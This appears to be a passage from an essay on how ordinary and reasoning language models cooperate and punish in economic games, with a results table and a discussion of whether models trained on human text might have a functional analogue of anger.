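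As earlier sections described, reasoning models tend to free ride in public goods games but readily punish a stranger's unfair split. Trained habits may also explain this odd combination. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found both behaviors in the same models. It compared ordinary and reasoning models from four companies in one-shot games, with 100 runs of each. The table shows results for three of the companies. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the model paid to punish someone who had failed to cooperate, either with the model itself or with another player.

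| Model | Cooperates in the public goods game | Punishes on its own behalf | Punishes on a stranger's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 79% | 100% |

DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the group, yet it gave up some of its own payoff to punish every stranger who failed to cooperate with someone else. Payoff calculation explains the free riding but not the punishment. The punishment does not look like personal anger either, which should be at least as strong when the model itself is the victim. GPT-4o punished on a stranger's behalf in 98% of runs but on its own behalf in only 13%. That pattern would make sense if the developer had trained the model to defend others and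 put its own interests last.

A plausible explanation is that the models apply different rules to different kinds of problem. The public goods game looks like an investment problem, which calls for comparing returns. Third-party punishment looks like a question about justice, where the approved answer is to punish. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the public goods decision into 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. In one example, GPT-4o's last step was to ensure its own self-interest, a goal that the reasoning may have introduced. If the explanation is right, describing a free rider as someone who cheats the group should make reasoning models contribute more. Guzman Piedrahita's community-project version of the game reduced o1-mini's free riding, which gives this prediction some support.

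The models could also punish cheats and still cheat themselves because they have something like anger without anything like guilt, which Frank treats as a separate emotion. But a player with only anger should punish more as the offence gets worse, and in Liu's third-party game the models punished slightly unequal splits about as often as very unequal ones.

The effect of reasoning varied by company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93% of runs with extended thinking on. Reasoning made the OpenAI and Google models punish less, while it made the DeepSeek and Claude models punish less on their own behalf but more on behalf of strangers.

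### Could imitation produce something that works like anger?

Imitation and a functional analogue of anger have so far appeared here as rival explanations. Both could be true if "imitation" describes how a model learned rather than what it does when it makes a choice. A model might learn entirely from human text and still end up with an internal state that responds to unfairness.

A model trained on human text has to predict what people do after someone wrongs them, in novels, court reports and online arguments as well as in ultimatum games. An internal quantity that rises with the seriousness of the offence, falls after an apology and makes retaliation more likely would help with all of these texts, whereas a memorised table of refusal rates would help only with ultimatum games. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it might produce such a quantity, and the emotion vectors that Anthropic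 found in Claude are candidates. The same network produces the model's answer when the model itself receives an offer. If a low offer raises this quantity, and the quantity makes refusal more likely, the model has a functional analogue of anger, regardless of how it acquired it.

People also learn how to behave from descriptions of behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games. They call this a human form of data leakage, but the students still made their own choices.

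This argument shows that learning from human text does not rule out a functional analogue of anger. Human-like refusals in a famous game are therefore not evidence against one, and neither is a model's ability to name the game. But if a model's threshold for refusing stays the same when the payoffs change, that is still evidence against one, because a state that responds to the stakes should respond to that change.

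The argument does not show that any model has such a state. A large model can store many separate patterns, so it may never need a single quantity that covers them all. Even a model that tracks characters' anger accurately may not use that information when it is the player. GPT-5 mini may be an example. It would accept a few cents, possibly because later training taught it to answer as a patient assistant would.

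Frank's theory faces another difficulty. Even if a model's refusals do come from an anger-like state, one sentence in the prompt may be able to switch that state off. A proposer who knows this can't count on the responder refusing an unfair offer, because whoever writes the responder's prompt can remove the threat. A disposition installed by training, like those of Lu's copies, is harder to remove because it lies in the model's parameters. But other players can't see it, since the copies run through the same interface as the ordinary GPT-4o. For the disposition to deter them, they would need a record of the copy's past choices or some other way to identify it.
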